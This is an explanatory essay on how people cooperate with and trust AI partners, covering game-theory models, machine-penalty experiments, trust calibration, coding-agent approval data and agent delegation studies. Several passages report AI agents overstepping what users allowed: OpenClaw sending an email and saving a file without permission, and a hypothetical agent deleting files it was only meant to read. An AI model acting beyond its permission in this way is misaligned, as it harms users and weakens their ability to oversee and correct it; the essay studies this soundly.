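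In a game called the *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. It takes both of them to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each gets 4 points if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hare is worth 3. If a person thinks their partner will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* points on average, which is more than the hare is worth when *p* is above 0.75. Someone who is 60% sure their partner will hunt stag should therefore hunt hare, while someone who is 90% sure should hunt stag. Nobody gains by hunting hare when their partner hunts stag, so a person needs only a sufficiently confident prediction in order to cooperate.

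In a *social dilemma*, each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. The gain from defecting is therefore

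$$(4p + 1) - 3p = p + 1.$$

Defecting gains a person 1 point if the partner also defects and 2 points if it cooperates. So the more likely they think the partner is to cooperate, the more they expect to gain by defecting. Anyone who cooperates in a single round of this game must care about something besides their own points.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever, a strategy called *grim trigger*. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. Someone who always cooperates with this partner earns an average total of 3/(1 − δ). Someone who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Always cooperating earns at least as much when δ is 0.5 or more.

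If δ is 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average, and the expected totals against three kinds of partner are as follows.

| Partner | Cooperate until the partner defects | Defect every round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 15 | 25 |
| Cooperates until the first defection | 15 | 9 |
| Always defects | 4 | 5 |

The first two partners both cooperate in the first round and keep cooperating with anyone who cooperates with them, but only one of them retaliates against a defection. The best reply is to cooperate if the partner retaliates and to defect in every round if it doesn't. Someone who knows that their partner is one of these two should cooperate only if they are more than 62.5% sure that it retaliates. The belief that matters most in a repeated game is therefore how the partner will respond to a defection. Being certain that a machine will start by cooperating is not enough to make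 cooperation the best choice.

### People exploit machines they expect to cooperate

The *machine penalty* is the drop in human cooperation when people know that their partner is a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Deroy and colleagues (2021) found evidence against the obvious explanation, that people expect machines to defect. In nine experiments, people played four classic social dilemmas and a new game of reciprocity with either another person or an AI agent. Participants trusted the AI to cooperate but were less willing to cooperate with it than with a person, which the researchers called *algorithm exploitation*. Bahador Bahrami, one of the senior researchers, says people are "fine with letting the machine down" in LMU's account of the study, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*.

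The best evidence comes from a two-player trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The first player gains on average by passing if they correctly think the chance of getting 70 points is above 30/70, or about 43%. The second player doesn't have to predict anything, because the first player has already cooperated.

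*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the original American results with those of 600 people in Japan, who followed the same instructions in translation. Each participant played one round of either the trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. The percentages who cooperated were as follows.

| Game and role | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
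|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American first players trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person. But when the AI moved first and trusted an American player, only 34% of players gave it a fair return, compared with 75% for a human partner. At those rates, an AI that passed the decision to an American player would earn about 24 points on average, less than the 30 it could get by ending the game, while a person who passed the decision would earn about 52.

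Americans behaved similarly in the prisoner's dilemma. Of those playing with an AI, 51% expected it to cooperate, compared with 59% of those playing with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who expected cooperation, 54% cooperated with the AI and 71% with the person. A low opinion of the AI's intentions can't explain either result. A belief that the AI wouldn't retaliate can't explain them either, because there was only one round, so human partners couldn't retaliate.

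### Guilt and country

Guilt, as well as points, could make people cooperate. Suppose exploiting a cooperative partner feels as bad as losing *k* points. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the gain from defecting becomes *p* + 1 − *kp*. If *k* is 3, this is 1 − 2*p*, and the person should cooperate whenever they think the partner is more than 50% likely to do so. Guilt this strong makes the prisoner's dilemma work like a stag hunt. If *k* is zero, expecting cooperation makes defection more tempting. So a person could expect the same of a human and a machine, feel guilty only about exploiting the human, and reasonably cooperate with the human but defect against the machine.

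After the game, participants rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a human rated their guilt at 1.5 on average, while those who had exploited an AI rated it at 0.7. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, and those who had exploited a human felt about as much guilt. These ratings fit the idea that guilt discourages people from exploiting each other, and that it does less to discourage Americans from exploiting machines.

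The ratings are weak evidence that guilt is the cause. Participants gave them after deciding, when they may have been justifying their choice. Only defectors gave ratings, so the ratings leave out anyone whom guilt had stopped from defecting. Karpus and colleagues treat the link as a correlation and suggest other possible reasons for the Japanese results. For example, Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, even with a machine, or may be quicker to imagine a person who benefits from its winnings.

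The results don't establish their paper's claim that exploitation was absent in Japan. When second players in the trust game are combined with prisoner's dilemma players who expected cooperation, 61% of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a person. The difference could be due to chance, but the study had only a 23% probability of detecting a real effect of that size. There is better evidence that exploitation was weaker in Japan than in the US. The odds of cooperating with an AI, relative to the odds with a person, were 2.8 times as high in Japan as in the US (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Most of the evidence for this difference comes from the trust game.

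"Culture" here means country of residence, so the comparison can't separate the effects of cultural beliefs about machines from those of language or economic circumstances. The data from both countries also predate the widespread use of chatbots.

### When the machine plays for a person

In these games, the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone, so a player who took 100 points and left the machine with none hurt nobody. Americans might have felt less guilt because they correctly judged that no one would lose money.

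Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, ran a laboratory experiment with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma in single rounds and in games with a fixed number of rounds. The researchers recorded participants' expectations and choices, so they could identify those who defected while expecting their partner to cooperate. People were more likely to do this to an artificial agent than to a human partner, even though a person stood to benefit from the agent's winnings, so the absence of a human victim can't fully explain the difference.

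*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a *PNAS Nexus* study in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation towards partners who had an AI making decisions for them. When people were unsure whether an AI was making the decisions, they behaved normally. Knowing that a machine is deciding seems to be what changes people's behaviour, even when a human bears the consequences.

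But Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found lower cooperation with the machine only in the repeated game, not in single rounds. If people simply felt less guilt about cheating machines, the difference should have appeared in single rounds too, as it did in the American data. Expected retaliation might explain the pattern, because it can affect a choice only when there are later rounds. For example, someone who thinks a machine will go on cooperating after a defection has more reason to defect early. To test this, researchers would need to know what people expected the partner to do after a defection, as well as whether they expected it to cooperate.

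### Repeated games with a language model

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, a language model, and told them what they were playing with. Each participant played seven games, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. With a grim-trigger partner, who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, cooperating earns at least as many points on average as defecting if the chance of another round is at least 35%.

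Participants could chat freely with the model, either before every round or only before the first round of each game. Anwar and Georgalos compared the results with those of 108 people who had played the same game with each other in an earlier study by Dvorak and Fehrler. Average cooperation rates were as follows.

| Partner and timing of chat | First three games | Last three games | All seven games |
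|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, before first round | 79% | 83% | 81% |
| Human, before first round | 60% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, before every round | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Human, before every round | 74% | 99% | 87% |

When people could chat only before the first round, they cooperated more with the AI in the first three games than people did with each other, so there was no machine penalty at the start. But pairs of people then learned to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation with the AI hardly changed. People don't always exploit a machine that they expect to cooperate, since they cooperated with this one more than 80% of the time when it could retaliate.

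Anwar and Georgalos estimated which of six standard strategies people were following, allowing for occasional mistakes. In the last three games with chat only at the start, the method assigned 49% of people with AI partners to grim trigger and 55% of those with human partners to *tit for tat*. Tit-for-tat players copy their partner's last move, so they forgive a partner who returns to cooperation. With chat before every round, the method assigned 71% of people with human partners to unconditional cooperation, while those with AI partners were spread across the strategies.

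Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people protect themselves against the AI with threats of punishment and don't become less guarded with experience. That is plausible, but the estimates can't show it clearly, because grim trigger, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves until somebody defects. The researchers also inferred a lack of trust from how participants played, which may not reflect how much participants trusted the AI.

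Cooperation with the AI may also have stopped rising because the AI did not learn between games. The researchers reset GPT-5.2 before each game, so a participant who had learned to cooperate met the same inexperienced partner every time. When people play each other, their partners are learning too, so one person's growing willingness to cooperate encourages others to cooperate. The human games also took place in a different laboratory, with shorter periods for chat. A fairer test would run both kinds of game in the same laboratory, with some human partners who were new to the game each time.

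Chatting before every round, rather than only at the start, raised cooperation between people by about 11 percentage points but raised cooperation with the AI by less than one point. GPT-5.2 could discuss the game at length, so a lack of conversation can't explain this. About 26% to 30% of people's messages to the AI contained a commitment to cooperate, compared with 5% to 9% of messages between people. People also asked about their partner's strategy far more often when that partner was the AI. When they could chat only at the start, 8% of their messages to the AI were emotional or social, compared with 17% between people. These shares were almost the same when people chatted before every round, so coldness towards the AI doesn't easily explain why the extra conversation didn't help.

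### Promises and fairness

People still cooperate more with some machines than with others, even when nobody can retaliate later. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its human partner, the selfish agent aimed only to raise its own score, and the fair agent balanced its own interest with the common one, giving slightly more weight to its own. The 1,152 participants were students in three Chinese cities. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every time, so a partner could not retaliate in a later round. Before each choice, the two players exchanged four messages.

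The researchers told half of the participants whether their partners were humans or machines. In this half, people cooperated with fair agents about as much as they did with each other. The difference was 0.11 standard deviations, which could be chance, but with 144 participants in each group, cooperation with fair agents could still be up to about a third of a standard deviation lower. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with cooperative agents than between humans, and about one standard deviation lower with selfish agents. The main results were the same for participants who knew only that a partner might be a machine.

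The cooperative agent nearly always cooperated, and people noticed. They rated it as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than a human partner, but cooperated with it less. All three agents often reached agreements to cooperate, so communication was not the problem. People broke their promises to the cooperative agent more often than their promises to the fair one.

The fair agent sometimes broke its promises, mostly to avoid being exploited or ending up with less than its partner. Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. They take this as a sign of *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to cooperate combined with a readiness to stop when the other side doesn't.

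The payoffs alone can't explain the result. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who is certain their partner will cooperate expects to gain 2 points by defecting, and one who thinks the chance is 80% still expects to gain 1.8. People may have cooperated because they thought others would. Wang and colleagues offered a bonus for correctly estimating how much other participants had cooperated. These estimates were higher for fair agents than for cooperative agents or humans, and were the best predictor of a person's own cooperation. However, people gave the estimates after playing and may have assumed others had behaved as they did.

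The three agents differed in their aims and their messages to people as well as in how often they kept promises, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine should sometimes break promises. To isolate the effect of broken promises, researchers would have to vary how often an agent breaks them while keeping its persona and messages the same.

The results also complicate the comparison between Japan and the US, because these students were in China and cooperated less with a reliably kind machine than with other people. Reluctance to exploit machines therefore isn't shared across East Asia.

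### Expecting a rational machine

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be more rational than humans. Economists often study such beliefs with a guessing game in which players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and should choose about 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22. If everyone is perfectly rational and expects the same of everyone else, they all choose 0. A person who chooses lower numbers against an AI than against people probably expects the AI to reason further ahead.

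In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a rational partner that cares only about its own score will defect, so people who see machines this way should expect less cooperation from them. The American participants didn't clearly expect less. The second players in the trust game had already seen the machine cooperate, so expecting a selfish, rational partner can't explain why they exploited it. In the Chinese experiment, participants with AI partners cooperated more if they thought their partners were more intelligent. If people equate intelligence with selfishness, this explanation predicts the opposite.

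In repeated games, people can be more willing to cooperate with a machine they believe is rational, because a rational partner has a reason to punish defection. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma online with learning algorithms that either imitated human play or maximised profit. The game-theoretic threshold for when cooperation should be possible predicted people's behaviour better when they played against the profit-maximising algorithms. People may pay closer attention to the incentives when they believe their partner does too. Anwar and Georgalos cite a similar suggestion by Bayer and Renou that people stop trying to take a machine's point of view and reason about it by rules instead.

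### When the machine is one member of a group

A person who cheats a machine in a group may also be cheating the group's human members. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested groups of four in which one member was a simple program. The researchers told some groups that this member was an AI and others that it was human. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally.

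Each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every player. A player who kept a token was therefore 0.625 tokens better off, while each of the other three lost 0.375. If everyone gave everything, each player would finish the round with 150 tokens, compared with 100 if nobody gave anything.

The 236 participants began by giving 40 to 50 tokens and ended by giving around 30 to 40. They gave about the same amount whether they thought the fourth member was a human or an AI. The estimated difference was less than one token, and the data rule out a difference of more than about four. People gave more when the rest of the group had given more in the previous round, and this response was no weaker in groups with an AI.

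Mutzner and colleagues conclude that group norms work the same way when one member is a machine, and that behaviour matters more than identity. But people's contributions also hardly varied with the program's behaviour, whether it always gave 100 tokens, matched the previous average or gave nothing. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had done or exploit it without also taking from the two other people. The experiment rules out the idea that merely having a machine in the group noticeably reduces cooperation, but it doesn't test how people treat a machine they can single out.

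People may treat machines differently when no other people are present. Mutzner and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people who thought all their partners were machines cooperated less than people did with humans. Letting players punish one another raised cooperation, but the gap closed only when they could also reward one another. If people had defected only because they expected no retaliation, punishment should have been enough.

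### Why the results disagree

| Study | Setting | Cooperation with machines compared with humans | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, US data | One round | Lower | People expect machines to defect |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japanese data | One round | No reliable difference | People in every country exploit machines equally |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | One round, or a fixed number | Same in one round, lower over several | Exploiting a machine hurts no person |
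| Wang and colleagues | Chat, new partner each round | Lower for cooperative and selfish agents, similar for fair ones | Machines can't communicate or seem trustworthy |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Chat, same partner throughout a game | Similar or higher at first, lower later | People always exploit a cooperative machine |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Group of four | No noticeable difference | Having a machine in the group is enough to reduce cooperation |

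Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. The group experiment found no penalty, but its participants couldn't single out the machine. Participants in the American trust game could take the machine's money directly, and the penalty there was large. Defecting was also riskier against GPT-5.2 in Britain than against the cooperative agent in China, because the British participants would probably face the same partner in the next round and it might retaliate, whereas the Chinese participants would have a new one.

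The single-round results are harder to reconcile. Americans cooperated less with machines, but participants in the experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues did not. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, 2025), 402 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and by gender. According to Mutzner and colleagues, cooperation with human and AI partners did not differ significantly. The country, the description of the machine and the year may all matter, but the studies differed in too many of these at once to show which do.

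In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that 30 people cooperated at different rates with partners described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model, even though GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves for all three. Each person played 50 rounds with each partner. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) reports that about 60% to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word over repeated trials, whether it was a human or an AI. Jiang and colleagues' sample was small, but both results could hold if a partner's good record matters more than its label in some games but not others.

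No single explanation accounts for all of these results. Lower guilt fits the American single-round games best, and expected retaliation fits the high cooperation with GPT-5.2. Researchers could separate the two by pairing people with the same cooperative machine in a repeated game and truthfully telling only some of them that it would defect if they did. If the warning raised cooperation, expected retaliation would be part of the reason. Any remaining difference between how much people cooperated with this machine and with a human who followed the same rule would need another explanation, such as guilt.

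## What makes people trust an AI partner

Trust matters when a person has something to lose and the other side has yet to act. Most Americans who moved second in the trust game took the machine's money, but that choice didn't require trust, because the machine had already moved and could no longer hurt them.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person.

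### Trust, reliance, accurate expectation and liking

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. A person's beliefs about an agent shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a developer may believe that a coding agent's last twenty changes were sound, feel confident about the next one (trust), decide to accept it unread, and then accept it (reliance).

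Trust is easy to confuse with reliance, and also with predicting an agent correctly or enjoying its company. But any one of the four can occur without the other three:

- *Accurate expectation.* A player who knows that a program defects in every round can predict it perfectly without trusting it, depending on it or liking it.
- *Trust.* A pilot wrongly expects an autopilot that she finds irritating to cope with a severe storm, but when the storm comes she has no time to switch it on.
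- *Reliance.* A clerk has to use his employer's scheduling program. He dislikes it, doubts its results and never knows what it will do next.
- *Liking.* Someone enjoys a chatbot's jokes but has no idea how it would handle money and wouldn't let it near their bank account.

Reliance without trust also happens outside invented examples, as with the graduate students who kept using language models they distrusted.

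Many researchers instead use the definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions: people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, which produces trust as an intention. The more serious a mistake would be, the surer a person needs to be, as with the users who had to be 99% sure of a language model before relying on it.

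Suppose someone is 95% sure that an agent will write a good email. If a bad draft wastes as much time as a good one saves, they should let the agent write a draft, because they need to be only 50% sure. If sending a bad email would do 50 times as much harm as a bad draft, they would need to be 98% sure (50/51) to let the agent send it, so they should check it first. They trust the agent equally in both cases, so a researcher who sees only what people delegate can't tell low trust from high risk.

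*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in an agent and the agent's capabilities. Lee and See call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. People also need to calibrate their trust to each function, since an agent may deserve trust to search files but not to delete them.

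### Warmth and competence

People quickly judge a stranger on two dimensions. *Warmth* is how well the stranger's aims seem to fit with their own, and *competence* is how well the stranger can achieve those aims. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether people judge game-playing agents the same way, and whether these judgements predict people's preferences between agents more accurately than the points they earn with each agent.

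In the game Coins, two players move around a small room where coins appear in each player's colour. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. A player always gains by grabbing the nearest coin, but the pair does best if both take only their own colour. If both grab every coin they can, about half the coins they take are the partner's colour. For each coin taken, one player then gains 1 point and the other loses an average of 1 point, so the pair gains nothing overall.

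McKee and colleagues trained their agents by *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. They trained the selfish agents to pursue their own points and the prosocial agents to seek an even balance between their own points and their partner's. The selfish agents soon learned to collect coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone, and their joint score stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but their joint score rose. The researchers then made a clumsy version of each agent by overriding half of its moves, which gave them four agents.

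In the first experiment, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds and met all four agents. After each round, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it was. The first two ratings formed a warmth score, and the other two formed a competence score. After every two rounds, participants said which of the two agents they preferred.

As intended, the training led people to see prosocial agents as much warmer than selfish ones, and precise agents as more competent than clumsy ones. Perceived warmth and competence together predicted participants' preferences better than their own scores did, with a fit of 0.44 versus 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding these impressions to the score also improved the prediction, so people's preferences reflected more than how much they had earned.

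A second experiment, with 99 people, raised every payoff by 2 points so that nobody could lose points, and had similar results. In the third, 301 people each played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of the agent again predicted this choice better than the score did, with a fit of 0.24 compared with 0.10. Because the choice decided how they would play, this result makes it less likely that participants in the earlier experiments were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

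Perceived warmth mattered most. For each step up in warmth, the odds of preferring an agent or choosing to play with it again were 2.1 to 2.6 times as high. Perceived competence slightly lowered people's preference for an agent in the first two experiments and made no reliable difference in the third. McKee and colleagues had not expected this.

People may have penalised competence partly because a skilful selfish partner does more damage, since they preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the precise one. But with the higher payoffs, a partner that picked up a coin of its own colour also earned the participant 2 points. This should have made skill in a prosocial partner more attractive, yet competence still counted against an agent by about as much. Some participants also wrote that they felt bad about taking coins from an agent that was "too nice", which fits poorly with Americans' readiness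 to exploit machines in the trust game.

McKee and colleagues controlled how the agents behaved, so we can be fairly confident that this behaviour caused people's impressions. We can be less sure that the impressions caused their preferences, because someone who enjoyed a round might call the agent warm for that reason. The experiments also measured whom people wanted to play with, which is closer to liking than to trust, since players in Coins don't delegate tasks to their partners. In the human teams described by Chen and colleagues, perceived competence was the main influence on delegation.

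### One chatbot, three introductions

People can form a view of an agent's motives before it has done anything. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told each participant that a conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then let them talk to it. As Zewe explains in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the chatbot offered mental health support and was the same for everyone. Participants who thought it was caring rated it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The descriptions had more effect when the chatbot ran on a more sophisticated model.

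Participants may have interpreted similar replies differently, much as people read more confidence into a fast answer from a robot than from a person. But the replies could also have differed. One of the researchers told MIT News that describing an AI to users changes how they behave towards it, which in turn changes how it responds. Someone who expects a caring listener may write more openly and politely than someone who expects manipulation, and get a warmer reply.

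This makes a belief about motives hard to correct through experience, because the belief helps produce the evidence for it. Two people may have opposite opinions of the same chatbot and each be right about how it treats them, but they would be wrong to assume that it treats everyone that way.

Comparing people who perceived caring motives with those who didn't gives weaker evidence than comparing the three introductions, because people who believed the caring description may already have been more willing to trust a chatbot. The researchers also warn that people could use similar introductions to deceive others about an AI's motives.

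### Trust over hundreds of sessions

As people use an agent longer, its track record should affect their trust more than how it was introduced. Some of the best data on this come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve each action, though they could choose to let it work without asking.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures showing that new users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does in response to one prompt), compared with 5% for new users.

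Anthropic explains the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise, even though the first suggests more trust and the second less. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions may also come from longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which a language model rated how well each user understood the task. A prompt led to about 5 actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, experienced users would interrupt slightly less often per action, about 0.75 times per 100 actions compared with once for new users. This is a rough check, because understanding a task is different from having used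 Claude Code many times.

One of several possible explanations for the rise in automatic approval is that people learn to trust the agent as they watch it succeed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's report, favours this explanation because the rise is gradual. It adds that some users may instead be changing the default settings to suit themselves once they know the product.

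People may also change the settings because the requests are tedious. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently don't agree to everything. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may turn off the requests without becoming any more confident about dangerous commands.

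The third explanation is self-selection. Suppose half of new users give automatic approval in 40% of their sessions and the other half never do. The average for new users is 20%. If everyone in the second group quits before reaching 750 sessions, the average among those who remain is 40%, even though nobody has changed how often they give automatic approval. The real pattern may be less extreme, but people who distrust a tool are probably less likely to use it 750 times.

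Learned trust probably explains some of the rise, but these averages don't show how much. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session and periodically ask how much they trust the agent. If individuals gave more automatic approval over time, self-selection couldn't be the whole explanation. If their approvals rose while their trust stayed the same, convenience would be a better explanation than learned trust.

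People also keep supervising the agents they rely on. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code they left to it. Even more often, they objected to its work after a turn had ended, and this included people who left all the code to the agent ("vibe coding"). But their supervision missed a good deal. Vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, although differences in the projects or the people could explain some of that gap.

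### Letting an agent act

An agent that sends messages or edits files can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send email from the user's computer. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience of agents. They rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

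| Task | Success | Trust | Want it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The exception was the email, which OpenClaw sent without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this as a risk, even though most thought the email was adequate. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to stop for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which the person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. Eight students had a milder version of this reaction in the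 scheduling task, when they were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder.

The researchers conclude that people trust an agent task by task. They also suggest that students objected to the email because it could not be undone and another person would see it. Their evidence is that checking the file for submission, a high-stakes task, caused no such reaction. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, so the student still made the final decision. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain some of the fall in trust. The evidence on permission is stronger, because students wanted to be asked first far more for the email than for any other task.

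What people say they want may differ from what they do. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 tasks on a website for managing users and posts. Fifty of the students could either do the tasks themselves or ask an AI assistant to do them. They sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting records and 0.25 when updating them. The differences between types of task could be due to chance (p = .086), but the study found no sign that students held back from delegating deletions, the most destructive tasks.

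This experiment used records from a website built for the study, so deleting the wrong one would have done the students little harm. The website also showed the result of each completed request. The students with OpenClaw also used a test account, but an email to a professor may be easier to imagine going wrong. Dizon and colleagues acknowledge that counting messages is a crude measure, because people may handle a risky task by wording their request more carefully.

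Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Even people told to use it as much as possible used it only slightly more on average than those free to choose, and some hardly used it at all. A general willingness to trust automation might explain this, since Biswas and colleagues found that it raised people's initial expectations of an AI. But Dizon and colleagues didn't measure trust, so this explanation is untested.

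### Learning when to silence a teammate

People can learn whom to trust quite well when mistakes are frequent and easy to see. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams for a series of tournaments and chose teammates from 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, players and agents raced to answer a question as the moderator read it aloud. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut all its members out of the question, so a team could *mute* an agent to stop it from answering for the rest of the game. Teams had to accept any answer given by an agent they hadn't muted.

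One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with a stated confidence of 90%. The correct answer was Christ, and someone immediately asked to mute the agent.

An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by never muting, and those teams achieved 79% of the gain they could have made if they had known in advance which questions the agents would get wrong. But only 9% of decisions came at the best possible moment, and 73% came too late. Some delay is unavoidable because a team usually has to see an agent make mistakes before having a reason to mute it.

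In another part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw the answers of two agents and then made a final choice. Muted agents still took part, so a team could distrust an agent's judgement about when to answer and still use its answers. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust.

Teams made few serious mistakes in this part. They gave up a correct answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt an agent's correct answer in 3.9%. They did much worse when one of the agents agreed with their wrong answer, failing to switch to the other agent's correct one 64.5% of the time. When the two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

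These players were experts and learned the correct answer soon after each decision. They also saw plenty of mistakes to learn from, since 29% of the answers the agents raced to give were wrong. At that rate, a team would see ten correct answers in a row only about 3% of the time.

### Why experience misses rare failures

Suppose that an agent oversteps its permissions once in every 1,000 sessions, for example by deleting files that it was only supposed to read. If each session carries the same risk, the chance that a user sees no such failure in *n* sessions is

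$$(1 - 0.001)^n.$$

If an agent fails in about 1 of every 1,000 sessions, a user has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 100 sessions and a 47% chance of seeing none in 750. By 750 sessions, Claude Code users were giving full automatic approval more than 40% of the time. A user would need about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A clean record should therefore do little to reassure users about rare failures. A user might at first think it equally likely that the agent never oversteps and that it oversteps once in 1,000 sessions. After 100 clean sessions, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it never oversteps from 50% to only about 52.5%. The same record would almost rule out an agent that oversteps once in ten sessions, so the user does have good evidence that the agent is usually safe.

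The difference matters when a single failure does a lot of damage. Suppose an agent saves five minutes per session but oversteps once in 1,000 sessions, and repairing the damage takes 100 hours. The average loss is then six minutes per session, more than the agent saves. Yet after 100 sessions, about nine in ten users will have saved more than eight hours and seen nothing go wrong. Their trust will seem well founded to them, although on average they would be better off not using the agent.

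Asking people to approve each action doesn't solve the problem if approving becomes a habit. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It reports that only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with automatic checks. But we would expect this decline within sessions if people learn to stop reading requests after a long run of safe ones.

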